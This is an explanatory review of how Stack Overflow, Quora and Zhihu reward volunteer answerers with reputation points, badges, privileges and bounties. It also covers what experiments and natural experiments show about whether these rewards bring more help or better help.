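# Reputation points and the quality of volunteer help on question-answering communities

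## How do question-answering sites reward people for helping?

A question-answering community is a website where anyone can post a question and strangers reply, mostly without pay. The best known is Stack Overflow, a site for computer programmers that Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened in 2008. It grew into Stack Exchange, a network of sites on many subjects. The American site Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu take questions on almost anything, and mathematicians and other scholars have their own forums. All of these sites depend on volunteers and reward them with points, badges, a larger audience and occasionally money.

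Economists and computer scientists have studied for well over a decade whether such rewards bring more help, or better help. Most of their research uses Stack Overflow, whose data are public, and dates from when the site was far busier than it is now. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) used the site's public database to count new questions each month. The count peaked at 207,169 in March 2014, then fell to 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to 969 in September 2026. The true fall is probably steeper, because the counts leave out deleted questions and there has been more time to delete questions from older months. The company disputes that the site is dead. Its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argued that the knowledge is still there and that people have changed how they reach it. Some of it now reaches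 them through AI. According to Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, the Stack Exchange network supplied about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a collection that many developers have used to train language models.

### Points on Stack Overflow

Each Stack Overflow user has a public total of reputation points, which come mainly from other users' votes. Users upvote posts they find useful and downvote posts they don't. The asker can also mark the reply that solved the problem as the accepted answer. A user can draw attention to a question by offering a bounty, which is some of their own points promised to whoever answers well. *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (May, Wachs and Hannak, 2018) lists the point values in force when it was written. The table follows that list except for the value of a question upvote, which the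 company has since raised.

| Event | Effect on the person who posted | Effect on someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote on an answer | +10 | none |
| Upvote on a question | +10 (+5 from 2010 to 2019) | none |
| Downvote on an answer | −2 | −1 to the downvoter |
| Downvote on a question | −2 | none |
| Asker accepts an answer | +15 | +2 to the asker |
| Answer wins a bounty | + the bounty | − the bounty, to whoever offered it |
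| Suggested edit passes review | none | +2 to the editor, up to 1,000 in all |
| Answer marked as spam | −100 | none |

An answer that receives 12 upvotes and one downvote, is accepted by the asker, and wins a 100-point bounty earns its author 120 − 2 + 15 + 100 = 233 points. The downvoter loses one point, the asker gains two for accepting the answer, and the person who offered the bounty loses 100. In this example, one person's bounty adds nearly as many points as the votes of thirteen people. Users can award all of these points without anyone having checked the answer.

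Stack Overflow also limits the points a user can earn from votes each day. *The Great Reputation Recalc Begins* (2010) described a limit of 200, which did not apply to points from acceptances and bounties. Under that rule, an answer that gets 40 upvotes in one day earns its author 200 points, the same as an answer that gets 20.

### The value of a question

When Stack Overflow opened, an upvote on a question or an answer earned 10 points. In March 2010 the company cut the question upvote to 5 and recalculated everyone's past points at the lower value. It argued in *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) that answers have more intrinsic value than questions, and that askers are already rewarded with answers. It also complained that a few users had posted hundreds or even thousands of questions and were collecting a steady trickle of votes on them. This complaint concerns point-chasing,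 which means choosing what to contribute for the points it earns while staying within the rules. In *Optimizing for pearls not sand* (2011), the company repeated its argument for favouring answers and noted that the site had also been blocking low-quality questions since November 2010.

May and colleagues disputed the reasoning in 2018. They pointed out that there would be no answer without a question, and that one question can bring in several useful answers. They also thought that better duplicate detection had probably made it harder to farm points with repetitive questions, and that asking let people build a score without racing to reply first.

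The company came round to much the same view in November 2019. Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* put the question upvote back to 10, again retroactively, and predicted that about 2.4 million people would gain points. Its main argument was that asking well is a skill. The asker has to describe a fault to someone who cannot see the machine, and has to know which parts of an error message matter. (The same post placed the original cut three years after the launch, which would make it 2011, but the company's own notice of the cut dates from March 2010.)

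Both changes seem to have relied more on judgement than on measurement. The 2010 post cited "existing data" without showing any, and the 2019 post mentioned effects on the community without quantifying them.

### Badges and privileges

Badges are public awards for reaching fixed targets. They come in bronze, silver and gold and add nothing to a user's point total. Some go to people whose posts reach a set number of upvotes. Others go to people who edit posts for clarity or visit the site on enough consecutive days, so the company can use badges to encourage work that votes hardly reward. The Populist badge covers cases where the voters and the asker disagree. It goes to the person who wrote a question's highest-scoring answer when that answer has more than double the score of an accepted answer that scores above 10 (Stack Overflow, 2026). Twenty-one people earned it in February 2026.

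Privileges are powers that a user unlocks at set numbers of points. Upvoting takes 15 points and downvoting 125, so whoever wrote the 233-point answer above could do both with the points from that answer alone. For most of the site's history, it took 2,000 points to edit other people's posts without review and 3,000 to vote to close a question to new answers. Users with the highest totals get "many of the same tools available to the site moderators", according to a company statement quoted in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021). The moderators themselves are elected. Stack Overflow's *Membership has its privileges* (2010) introduced a page that lists every privilege and shows the user's progress towards each as a percentage.

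Stack Overflow's lowest reputation thresholds have recently become less important. In its November 2025 round-up, Stack Overflow (2025) announced "free votes", which let newcomers vote before they have 15 points, and said it considered early voting one of the best ways to bring new users back. Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) listed immediate contribution by new users as an aim, and public chat rooms have since opened to registered users from their first day. Studies that apply the point thresholds to older data therefore describe stricter limits than newcomers face today. In early 2026 the company also tested a larger redesign that would have moved the site towards open discussion, but it dropped the plan after users objected, according to Briefly's *Stack Overflow abandons redesign beta after criticism*.

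### Quora and Zhihu

Quora has no equivalent of Stack Overflow's reputation score. Readers upvote and downvote answers, and an algorithm orders the answers using those votes and other signals. The asker does not accept an answer, so a question never counts as settled. Successful answerers gain followers, who see their new answers in their feeds. Writers also supply a credential, such as "emergency physician", that appears beside their name. Profiles show follower counts, but a large following brings no power to edit or close other people's posts. For some years, Quora's staff also awarded a Top Writer honour, and the company has paid some contributors. By August 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), Quora had turned itself into an aggregator of AI services, so research on its volunteers mostly describes an earlier site.

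Zhihu, which opened in 2011, is closer to Quora than to Stack Overflow. Readers can agree or disagree with an answer and separately thank its author, whose profile shows their total agreements and followers. Under a ranking method that Zhihu described in 2014, votes count for more when they come from people with a good record in the topic, so proven answerers gain influence over the order of answers without any visible score. Zhihu also verifies some professional credentials and gives a mark of distinction to strong answerers in particular topics. It has also rated users with a number called the Salt Value, which covers conduct as well as writing. This is Zhihu's closest equivalent to a Stack Overflow total, but it is not a sum of votes. Zhihu also has several paid programmes.

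### Four uses of one number

An upvote on Stack Overflow has several consequences at once, so an effect attributed to "points" in a study may come from any of them.

Question-answering sites give reputation points partly to thank people for helping. In Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), Spolsky suggested that points have a modest effect, comparing Stack Overflow's with those of Duolingo, a language-learning app. He argued that nobody learns French for the points, but someone who is already learning might open the app every day to keep up a streak. On this view, points should encourage people who already want to help and do little for anyone else.

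Wachs and colleagues stress that votes also affect how a site ranks posts in search and on its pages, so an upvoted question gets more readers and a better chance of an answer. Its author may come back because the upvote was encouraging or because somebody solved the problem, and researchers can't distinguish these reasons by counting return visits alone.

Outsiders can read a user's reputation total as a sign of skill. It appears beside everything the user posts, and May and colleagues noted in 2018 that recruiters looked at Stack Overflow profiles and that the site offered to turn a profile into a résumé. A few months before the 2010 cut, one programmer complained online that asking questions was the surest way to gain many points. In the blog post *Reputation rule changes on StackOverflow* (2010), he wrote that he would lose hundreds of points but welcomed the cut to 5, partly because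 employers would get a more accurate picture.

Finally, points give people power through the privileges they unlock. The 2019 recalculation shows how separable these uses are. It added no votes to any post, so nobody received a new thank-you. Yet some 2.4 million people stood to have a higher score to show, and some of them gained new powers over other people's posts, a responsibility the company asked them to take "reverently".

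On Quora and Zhihu, users still vote to thank writers and rank answers, but a writer's standing depends mainly on followers and credentials. Votes earn writers few or no privileges, so a finding about how people behave as they approach a privilege on Stack Overflow has no obvious equivalent there.

### How researchers measure a good answer

The vote count is the easiest measure of quality to obtain because every post has one. It reflects a post's popularity among people who saw it and were entitled to vote. Voters lose a reputation point when they downvote an answer, and they need more than eight times as much reputation to downvote as to upvote, so disapproval is likely to be under-recorded. Voters can also see the author's reputation total, and early answers have more time to collect votes. Earlier votes can also affect the final count. Wachs and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment on a social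 news site in which a single positive vote, placed at random, raised final ratings by 25%. Voters also apply different standards. Jon Skeet, one of the site's most prolific answerers, explained his own voting policy in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers* (Skeet, 2009) because he suspected that other people voted on different grounds.

Acceptance seems more reliable because the asker has presumably tried the answer, though the asker is also someone who didn't know the answer beforehand. The green check mark means only that the answer worked for that person, according to an explanation reproduced in *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019). Some askers never return to accept an answer, and those who do may not move the mark when a better one arrives.

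Both measures have a deeper problem as tests of whether points improve answers, because sites award points for votes and acceptances. If a site gave newcomers the right to vote, average scores might well rise the next month even if no answer had improved. May and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in their own work, since votes were their only information on the quality of the posts they counted.

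Measuring an answer's accuracy, meaning whether it is correct when someone tests it or an expert checks it, requires evidence from outside the voting system. Researchers can ask specialists to grade answers, preferably without seeing the score or the author's name. Grading is slow, so samples are small, and specialists disagree with one another. For programming questions, researchers can also run the code. The results are harder to dispute, but they cover only what the tester thought to try, and code that runs perfectly can still be insecure. This kind of test also can't be used for questions about tenancy law or grief.

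### What kind of study can show an effect

Much of the research reports correlations, meaning that two things go together. In May and colleagues' data, the top tenth of users by reputation wrote 68% of the answers and only 28% of the questions. This doesn't show that a high score motivates people to answer, because people earn a high score by answering, and the figures would look much the same if nobody cared about points. Skill and spare time could also lead people to both answer more and score higher. Statistical controls help with measured causes, but researchers rarely measure spare time.

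A natural experiment uses a change that the researchers did not make, and compares people it affected with similar people it did not. Researchers could use the 2019 recalculation this way, because it lifted some users past a privilege threshold overnight, for questions they had asked years before, and left others just short of it. They could then follow both groups. The more alike the groups were beforehand, the more reliable the comparison would be. A before-and-after count would be much weaker evidence, because the company announced the new point value together with an improved form for asking questions, and the form alone might explain a rise in questions that winter.

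Wachs and colleagues ran an experiment on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. They gave newly posted questions zero, one or two anonymous upvotes at random and followed 22,856 askers. The median asker had 15 points, so a single upvote raised that total by two thirds. Random assignment should balance skill and spare time between the groups, so a later difference in behaviour can be attributed to the upvotes.

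However, the lottery assigned thanks and visibility together, since an upvote brings both, so the researchers needed further analysis to estimate how much each contributed. Users also deleted some questions before the follow-up, more of them from the group without extra votes, because unanswered questions are deleted more often. The researchers checked how much these uneven losses could distort the result, and the effects remained in the worst case they considered.

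## Do points and badges make people help more, and help better?

Wachs and colleagues gave their random upvotes to people who had asked questions. A year later, Jiang (2024), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, ran a similar experiment on Stack Overflow with people who had answered them. Each day from the end of August 2023 to January 2024, Jiang looked for users who had posted an answer three days earlier, leaving out deleted answers and those with more downvotes than upvotes. Jiang randomly chose 6,024 of the 12,182 people in the study to receive one anonymous upvote, worth 10 points. The other 6,158 received nothing. Jiang followed both groups until July 2024.

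Most of them were occasional helpers. The median user had written four answers and had 51 points, so the upvote raised that person's total by about a fifth. Jiang argues that the upvote barely made the answer more visible, because Stack Overflow's front page orders questions by recent activity. A vote can still lift an answer above others to the same question. If Jiang is right, any change in behaviour probably came from the encouragement or the points rather than from a larger audience.

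### The effect of one upvote

The upvote made people more likely to answer again. The table shows the share of the control group who posted at least one more answer, and how much higher that share was among people who received the upvote.

| Days after selection | Control group | Increase from the upvote | Increase relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17.8% | 2.7 percentage points | 15% |
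| 14 | 22.9% | 4.0 percentage points | 17% |
| 21 | 26.1% | 4.2 percentage points | 16% |
| 120 | 43.2% | 4.2 percentage points | 10% |

The control group had still not caught up after four months, which suggests that the upvote did more than lead people to post sooner what they would have posted anyway.

Over the first 21 days, people in the control group posted an average of 1.03 further answers, and the upvote added about 0.16, or 16%. The 6% in the paper's summary comes from a transformed version of the counts that gives less weight to very active users. The share of people who posted exactly one further answer rose by about two percentage points, as did the share who posted several.

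Jiang also found spillovers to activities that the upvote did not reward. Treated users were more likely to comment and to vote on other people's posts, although neither activity earns points. The share who cast at least one upvote rose from 37% to nearly 40%, and the share who cast a downvote rose from 5.5% to 6.6%. Treated users did not ask significantly more questions.

These results are for individual users, and the effect on the site as a whole could be smaller. Users compete to answer the same questions, so some of the extra answers may have gone to questions that someone else would soon have answered anyway. The experiment also tested only a single upvote, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company doubled everyone's votes and people came to expect them.

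### Appreciation or privileges

An upvote could encourage people because they like being appreciated, or because it brings them closer to a privilege. To separate the two, Jiang wrote down a model in which a user with R points has satisfaction

U(R) = γR + φq(R).

Here q(R) is the number of privileges that R points unlock, and φ is the weight people put on privileges. The weight γ covers everything people like about the points themselves, including status and the pleasure of having helped.

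Users in the model don't know how many upvotes their next answer will attract, so they estimate it from experience. Someone whose n past answers earned S upvotes expects θ(k + S)/(1 + nθ) upvotes on the next one, where k and θ describe their initial guess. One more upvote on an old answer raises the estimate by θ/(1 + nθ). If θ is 1, the estimate rises by half a vote after one past answer, a fifth of a vote after four, and about a twentieth after twenty. The user answers if the expected gain in points and privileges is worth the effort.

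So the newest users should respond most, if they are otherwise like everyone else. The experiment supports this only in part. The upvote raised the chance of answering again by 2.5 percentage points among people with one or two past answers, 4.4 among those with three or four, 6.3 among those with five to ten, and 3.8 among those with more than ten. Learning can explain why the effect was smaller for the most experienced users, but not why it was smallest for those with one or two answers. Perhaps many of them had only one thing they wanted to say.

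The model can also be used to test whether privileges explain why upvoted users answer more. A user with 70 points who gains 10 from an upvote passes the threshold at 75, which leaves the next privilege 20 points away. If privileges were all that mattered, this user should answer less. A user who goes from 87 to 97 is just short of the privilege at 100 and should answer more. In the experiment, both kinds of user answered more. The effect was 4.0 percentage points for users who reached or passed a threshold and 5.5 percentage points for those who came within 10 points of one. This difference could easily be due to chance. Privileges may have helped a little, but they can't have been the main reason users answered more.

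Jiang then fitted the model to the data and simulated a site with each motive removed in turn. The share of people answering fell to 26% of its normal level when points had no value in themselves, but only to 84% when there were no privileges. These figures are much less certain than the experimental ones. The two estimates of how people value privileges have standard errors about half as large as the estimates themselves. The model also has no separate term for people who enjoy solving problems whether or not anyone votes, so it can't show how many would keep answering if a site abolished voting.

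Zhihu, where votes unlock little or nothing, provides better evidence that upvotes work without privileges. *When Recognition Outweighs Popularity* (White, 2025) describes an experiment in which the marketing researcher Mengxia Zhang and her co-authors randomly gave 1,696 Zhihu users either extra upvotes or extra followers and tracked them for 303 days. Users who received upvotes wrote more and longer answers, and the effect lasted more than three months. Extra followers brought no comparable increase. Some users who were already prominent or active, and some men, wrote less after gaining followers and became less likely to upvote other people's work. White doesn't give the size of these effects, so they can't be compared with those on Stack Overflow.

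Zhang's explanation is that an upvote rewards a particular answer, while a follower rewards the person, who may then feel they have already succeeded. Writers with an audience may also have more to lose from a poor answer. Han, Li and Wang (2022) make a similar argument about badges in *Peer Recognition and Content Provision Online*. They found that a "best-answerer" badge and a badge for verified identity weakened the encouragement users got from their peers, and suggest that prominent writers worried about their reputation and privacy.

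### Answering to get a job

A high score on Stack Overflow can also impress employers. In *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, Xu, Nian and Cabral (2020) looked for evidence that this motivates users by following those who found a new job. After the move, these users cut the activity that earns reputation points by 23.7% and other activity by only 7.4%.

The first figure alone would not show that people had been answering to impress employers, because someone starting a job also has less spare time. The comparison with other activity is meant to account for this. *What Makes Geeks Tick?* (2014), an early draft by Xu, Nian and Cabral, explains the reasoning using answers and edits. Answers earn points and employers can see them. Editing other people's posts also takes time, but it earns established users no points. Having less time should therefore reduce both, while losing a reason to impress employers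 should mainly reduce answers. On this reasoning, the gap of 16.3 percentage points between the two falls measures the career motive.

The calculation assumes that, apart from the career motive, a new job changes people's interest in answering and in editing by the same proportion, which may not be true. A programmer who spends the first months of a job explaining code to new colleagues might lose interest in answering strangers but still correct typing errors. Editing also fits into shorter breaks. Xu and colleagues report evidence against this last explanation and against a mismatch between people's skills and their new work. The calculation may also err in the other direction and understate the career motive, because people who have just found a job may still want to impress the next employer.

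People might also have answered unusually often while job-hunting and then returned to their normal rate. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, found this pattern among some 22,900 open-source software developers. Those who moved for a job contributed more during the search, particularly to projects that made them more visible and in programming languages that employers value. This kind of career motive increases help while people look for work, but the help declines once they find it.

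The job-changers on Stack Overflow were also unusually active. Jiang notes that the 1,301 users in the published study had written an average of 256 answers each, compared with 18 in the upvote experiment. The company closed its job service in March 2022, before that experiment began, so upvotes encouraged people even when the site had no job service. It opened a new version in May 2024 and closed that too in 2026, according to former employee Viveret Steele's website. Stack Overflow (2025) still recommended participation as a way to build a "professional portfolio and network". AI may have made such a portfolio less convincing. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* reports research by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, who found that high-reputation users began to withdraw from the site faster in 2022 and thinks that AI has made real expertise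 harder to see.

### Working towards a badge

A badge for reaching a fixed target might affect people differently from an unexpected upvote, because they can anticipate it. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) models this effect. In the model, each user has a preferred way to divide their time between answering, voting, other activities on the site, and life away from the site. Departing from that division makes the user worse off, while earning a badge makes them better off. After every action, there is also some chance that the user will leave the site for good.

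Suppose a badge requires 25 votes. A user with 24 votes needs only one more, so it is worth putting off other things to vote. A user with 23 needs two more and might leave before casting them, so the incentive is slightly weaker. The further the user is from the badge, the weaker the incentive becomes. Once the user has earned the badge, it gives no further reason to vote, and the user goes back to dividing their time as they prefer.

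Anderson and colleagues compared this prediction with Stack Overflow's records from July 2008 to December 2010. They studied two voting badges: Civic Duty, which requires 300 votes, and Electorate, which requires 600 votes on questions and that question votes make up a minimum share of the user's votes. They aligned users by the day they earned a badge and averaged their activity on the days before and after. Votes of the rewarded kind rose substantially as that day approached and fell back almost immediately afterwards. People approaching the Electorate badge also voted less on answers, which suggests that some of the extra question votes came at the expense of another useful activity. Most other activity on the site hardly changed.

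The researchers also used their model to study how hard a badge should be to earn. An easy badge changes few actions, and a very hard one motivates hardly anyone. In one simulation, a user would normally have performed the rewarded action about 5 times before leaving, but the badge that produced the most extra effort required 75. That number depends on the assumed value of the badge, which nobody has measured, so it can't be applied to a real site. The general advice is to keep a goal ahead of users for most of their time on the site and to space several badges apart.

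*Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?* (Goes, Guo and Lin, 2016) found a similar rise and fall on a large knowledge-exchange site where users climb through ranks. People contributed more before they reached a rank and much less afterwards. The effects were smaller at higher ranks, so ranks may have the least influence on the experienced users whom a site would most like to keep.

### Why effort can seem to rise before a badge

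Part of the rise before a badge would appear in such charts even if nobody cared about badges. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) showed that the way researchers choose day 0 can produce this part of the rise.

Suppose a user votes at random, without thinking about a badge. Half of this user's days are quiet, with 2 votes, and half are busy, with 18.

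| Kind of day | Days out of 100 | Votes per day | Total votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 50 | 2 | 100 | 10% |
| Busy | 50 | 18 | 900 | 90% |

The user averages 10 votes a day and earns the Electorate badge with the 600th question vote. Since 90% of votes fall on busy days, the 600th has about a 90% chance of falling on one. On the day of the award, the user therefore casts an average of 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 2 = 16.4 votes. A chart averaging a thousand such users would be flat at about 10 except for a jump to 16.4 on day 0, the day of the award, and it would look as if people had made a final effort to win the badge.

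Hoernle and colleagues proved that if a user's activity is independent from day to day and the target is large, the expected activity on the day of the award is the user's daily mean plus the variance divided by the mean. In the example, the mean is 10 and the variance is 64, so the expected activity is 10 + 64/10 = 16.4. This false effect is larger for people whose activity is more uneven.

The rule applies only to the day of the award. Busy days often come together, so activity should also be higher on neighbouring days, but by about as much after the award as before it. That would not produce a long climb followed by a sudden drop. Anderson and colleagues also had some evidence that does not depend on choosing a day. They lined users up by the number of votes they had cast so far, and found that the next vote was more likely to be on a question as users approached 600 question votes and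 less likely after they passed it. This method doesn't favour busy days, so at least some of the effect was probably real.

To examine how many people respond to a badge, Hoernle and colleagues studied 6,916 users who earned the Electorate badge, which is awarded for voting, between January 2017 and April 2019. They followed each user for five weeks before the award and five weeks after. They chose voting because it earns no points that might explain a change in effort. They then compared three models on users whose records they had held back. The model that fitted best allowed each person to respond more or less strongly to the badge, while the other two assumed that nobody responded or that everybody responded equally.

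About 21% of the users responded strongly. At their peak they cast around 15 more question votes a day than they normally would have, and after the award their voting fell almost to nothing. Another 42% showed no change in their underlying rate, though their average jumped around the day of the award. The remaining 37% fitted neither description, perhaps because the model allowed only one pattern of response. Anderson and colleagues found that voting returned to roughly its earlier level, but they included only people who were active for at least 60 days on either side of the award, which may have left out many who lost interest.

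The 21% is a share of people who earned a difficult badge, so it is weak evidence about ordinary users. Electorate holders made up 0.18% of the site's voters but cast 38% of its votes. A survey gave broadly similar results. Of the 70 users who answered it for a payment of $10, 24% chose badges as a reason for taking part, 50% chose reputation and 87% chose increasing their own knowledge. People may not recognise or admit what motivates them, and those who clicked on an advertisement for a survey may differ from other users. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) also found that the response to badges varied with how often and how intensively people contributed.

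### Badges for a first attempt

In *On the Causal Effect of Badges*, Kuśmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez (2018) avoided the problem of day 0 by using a natural experiment, Stack Overflow's introduction of new badges in 2010. Each badge rewarded a user for doing something once. Users earned the Tag Editor badge for editing the description of a tag (a label that shows a question's topic), the Promoter badge for offering a bounty on their own question, and the Investor badge for offering one on somebody else's.

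The researchers measured how long people took to first use each action after earning enough points to unlock it. They then compared the change when the badge appeared with the changes on many dates without a new badge. If changes as large were common on those other dates, the badge probably had no effect.

The Tag Editor and Investor badges passed this test, and the Promoter badge did not. With the Tag Editor badge, the share of eligible users who made their first edit to a tag description each day rose about fourfold, from 0.02% to 0.08%. At those rates, roughly 8% of users would edit one within a hundred days, compared with 2% without the badge, so most users still wouldn't edit any.

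Kuśmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez think the badges worked where people had little other reason to act. People who offer a bounty on their own question want an answer, and many were already offering bounties before the Promoter badge existed. Editing a tag description mainly benefits strangers, so a small reward could make a difference. In support of this explanation, new descriptions appeared about ten times as fast after the badge was introduced for the less popular half of tags, but no faster for the most popular 1%, where editors already had a large audience.

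Another possible explanation for the increase in tag descriptions is that the badge may have told people they could write them, since Stack Overflow had only just introduced the feature. A general wave of interest in bounties is a less likely explanation for the Investor badge's results, because it should also have affected the Promoter badge, which the company introduced at about the same time. New tag descriptions also soon slowed to about the rate the researchers would have expected without the badge, possibly because volunteers had already described the tags that were just worth the trouble.

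### More answers and better answers

None of these experiments tested whether the extra answers were accurate. Jiang compared acceptance by the asker, net votes, length and the number of code examples among people who answered within 21 days, and found no significant difference between the upvoted and control groups. About 12% of the control group's new answers were accepted, and the estimate for the upvoted group was 0.3 percentage points lower. The margin of error runs from a fall of about two points to a rise of one and a half, so the study rules out a large fall in quality but not a modest one.

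The upvote also complicates the comparison because it changed who answered. People who answered again after an upvote had slightly weaker records than those who answered without one. Askers had accepted a share of their earlier answers that was about 1.8 percentage points lower. The upvote seems to have brought back some less successful answerers, who then did about as well as everyone else. White reports that Zhang's team used a language model to grade nearly 13,000 answers on Zhihu and found that upvoted users' answers had improved. A language model can apply the same standard to every answer, but it may reward length and polish, and the upvoted users also wrote longer answers.

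A study of a larger set of answers suggests that quality suffers when people answer very often. Krishna, Shrestha and von Krogh (2024), in *The double-edged sword of inflated help*, analysed 72,959 answers posted between 2017 and 2019 on Super User, a Stack Exchange site for computer users. Askers had accepted 31% of these answers. The researchers recorded how many points per answer each answerer had gained in the previous week, how many answers they had posted in those seven days, and how many they had ever written.

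People who had recently earned more points per answer were more likely to write an accepted answer. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 26 points per answer, was associated with about 21% higher odds of acceptance. The association was weaker for experienced users. This fits the idea that appreciation encourages people, especially beginners, to put more effort into their answers. But skill could also explain both the votes and the acceptances. In a further check, the researchers controlled for some lasting differences between people, but the same pattern could still appear if someone did well for a week while answering questions on a familiar subject.

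Up to a point, people who posted more answers in a week were more likely to have one accepted, but beyond that point they were less likely to. Krishna and colleagues explain the rise by practice, since people learn what askers need. They explain the fall by crowding out, in which a reward reduces the effort people put into a task for its own sake. Here, people pursuing points would post many answers and take less care over each. Experienced users have less to learn, and in the fitted model the initial rise almost disappears for someone one standard deviation above average in experience.

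The same curve appeared on two other Stack Exchange sites, Ask Ubuntu and Unix & Linux. But when the researchers replaced acceptance with the votes an answer received in its first year, the rising part disappeared and frequent answerers received fewer votes per answer. The evidence for a decline at high volumes is therefore stronger than the evidence that practice helps. The reason for the decline is uncertain, because the study did not measure motives or change anyone's rewards. Someone who posts 40 answers in a week may be hurrying to collect points, or may be working through old questions whose askers have left and will never accept an answer.

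Badges that count actions encourage people to do them carelessly. Anderson and colleagues found that users' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they won the Electorate badge than after, so some of the earlier votes may have been poor guides to quality. *How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?* addresses the same concern about badges awarded for the number of answers a user edits.

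Quality can also fall without anyone becoming careless. In *An (Almost) Free Lunch?*, Park and Lee (2016) studied a badge that recognised users' standing with their peers, comparing recipients with similar non-recipients before and after the award. Recipients contributed more for a short time, but the average quality of their contributions fell and stayed lower. Park and Lee found no sign that recipients were making less effort or picking easy questions. Quality fell mostly because recipients had begun to contribute on subjects outside their usual field.

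This increase came after the badge, whereas Anderson's voters and Goes's climbers did more before their reward and then stopped. The type of reward may explain the difference. A user working toward a 600th vote knows how many remain and has no further reason to continue after casting it. Recognition from others may come unexpectedly and encourage someone to do more, as the single upvote did in Jiang's experiment.

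A lower average does not necessarily hurt askers. Someone might write ten answers in their own field that specialists would grade 8 out of 10, then add five in a less familiar field that would earn 5. Their average falls from 8 to 7, although the first ten answers are as good as ever. If the five extra questions would otherwise have gone unanswered, their askers are probably better off, as long as the answers are right or the askers can tell when one is wrong. But if the new answers displace a specialist's, or mislead people who trust the badge beside the author's name, the site becomes more active and less useful to its readers. Park and Lee found that answering in less familiar fields helped the community cover a wider range of topics, which is some evidence for the more favourable case.

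## Do bounties bring better answers, or only more of them?

A bounty rewards an answer to one question, unlike upvotes and badges, which people can earn by helping anywhere on a site. When Stack Overflow introduced bounties in January 2009, it said that the site already worked well for smaller, simpler questions and that it hoped bounties would improve answers to harder ones.

### From offer to award

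If a programmer's question gets no useful reply, users can offer a bounty on it once two days have passed. Anyone with at least 75 points, whether or not they asked the question, can promise between 50 and 500 of their own points, in steps of 50. The site takes the points immediately and never refunds them, even if nobody answers.

For the next seven days, the site marks the question with the size of the bounty and shows it under a "featured" tab on the home page. The offerer has to wait 24 hours before awarding the bounty, which gives more people time to compete for it. After that, the offerer can give the whole sum to any answer except their own, including one posted before the bounty. If they haven't chosen after seven days, they have one more day, but the question is no longer featured. The site then applies automatic rules. The table shows what can happen to a 200-point bounty.

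| Outcome | Points to the answerer | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The offerer awards the bounty to an answer | 200 | 0 |
| The offerer makes no award, but asked the question and accepted an answer during the bounty | 200 | 0 |
| The offerer neither awards nor accepts, but an answer posted after the bounty began has a score of at least 2 | 100 | 100 |
| No answer qualifies | 0 | 200 |

Stack Overflow's original 2009 rules already included the two-day wait, the range of 50 to 500 points, the seven days on the featured tab and the automatic half-award. At first, only the asker could offer a bounty, and the site added 50 points to it. Stack Overflow's *Improvements to Bounty System* (2010) ended both rules. It also separated the award from acceptance, so the asker can accept one answer while the bounty goes to another. The company's help page for Stack Internal, its private product, still lists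 nearly the same rules.

Stack Overflow's *Bounty Reasons and Post Notices* (2011) added the extra day for choosing a winner, along with two rules that complicate any study of bounty size. If the same user offers several bounties on one question, the minimum doubles each time, from 50 to 100, 200 and 400. The featured tab also lists larger bounties higher, except in their last 24 hours, when it sorts them only by which ends first.

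### How many questions get solved

The largest study of these bounties is by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bounties on Technical Q&A Sites*. They collected 129,202 questions that received bounties between September 2011 and August 2017, and 12.4 million questions that didn't. They then set aside bounties that the site had awarded automatically, bounties on questions that already had an accepted answer, and 3,894 bounties that users had offered as thanks for an existing answer. That left 79,093 questions. (They also give 79,093 as the number of solved bounty questions, and it can't be both.)

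Of the questions with a bounty, 65.5% were solved, compared with 48.9% of the others. The 65.5% seems to be based on all 129,202 questions with a bounty, because 44,635 of the bounties, or 34.5%, expired without an award. If so, it includes automatic awards and thank-yous as solutions. Excluding the thank-yous would lower the rate only to about 64%, but excluding the automatic awards may lower it more.

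A bigger problem is that the comparison counts an ordinary question as solved if the asker accepted an answer, but a bounty question as solved if the offerer awarded the bounty, even if the asker never accepted an answer. Askers don't always return to accept an answer, but someone who has already given up 100 points has more reason to come back and choose one, since the points are otherwise wasted. Part of the 17-percentage-point gap may therefore come from solved questions being recorded more reliably when there is a bounty.

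Other differences make bounties look less effective than they are. More than a third of the questions whose bounties expired later got an accepted answer. The ordinary questions also include all the easy ones that somebody solved within an hour, while a bounty question has usually gone at least two days without a satisfactory answer.

Zhou and colleagues compared questions that were still unsolved after 100 days, so that the questions would be similarly hard. Of the 4,776 with a bounty, 2,605 (55%) were later solved, compared with 104,831 of the 6.3 million without one (1.7%). People offer bounties on questions they still care about, so this gap doesn't show that bounties make an old question 32 times as likely to be solved. Suppose that for every 1,000 old questions without a bounty, only 30 askers are still interested enough to return, and 17 of them accept an answer. The rate is 1.7% for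 all 1,000 questions but 57% for those 30. If only people as interested as those 30 offered bounties, about 57% of questions with bounties would be solved even if bounties had no effect.

Activity on the question page is better evidence that bounties have an effect. For each bounty question, the researchers drew 100 ordinary questions from each of its topics and compared them at the same age, counting new answers, comments and edits over seven days. The bounty questions had more of all three, while the ordinary ones had hardly any after their first two days. In most age groups, the typical bounty question also gained more answers and comments in the week after the offer than before it. One question from November 2009 had five answers when somebody put a bounty on it in January 2015, and it then received 12 more. The person offering a bounty might also rewrite the question or ask colleagues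 to look at it that week, but this is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

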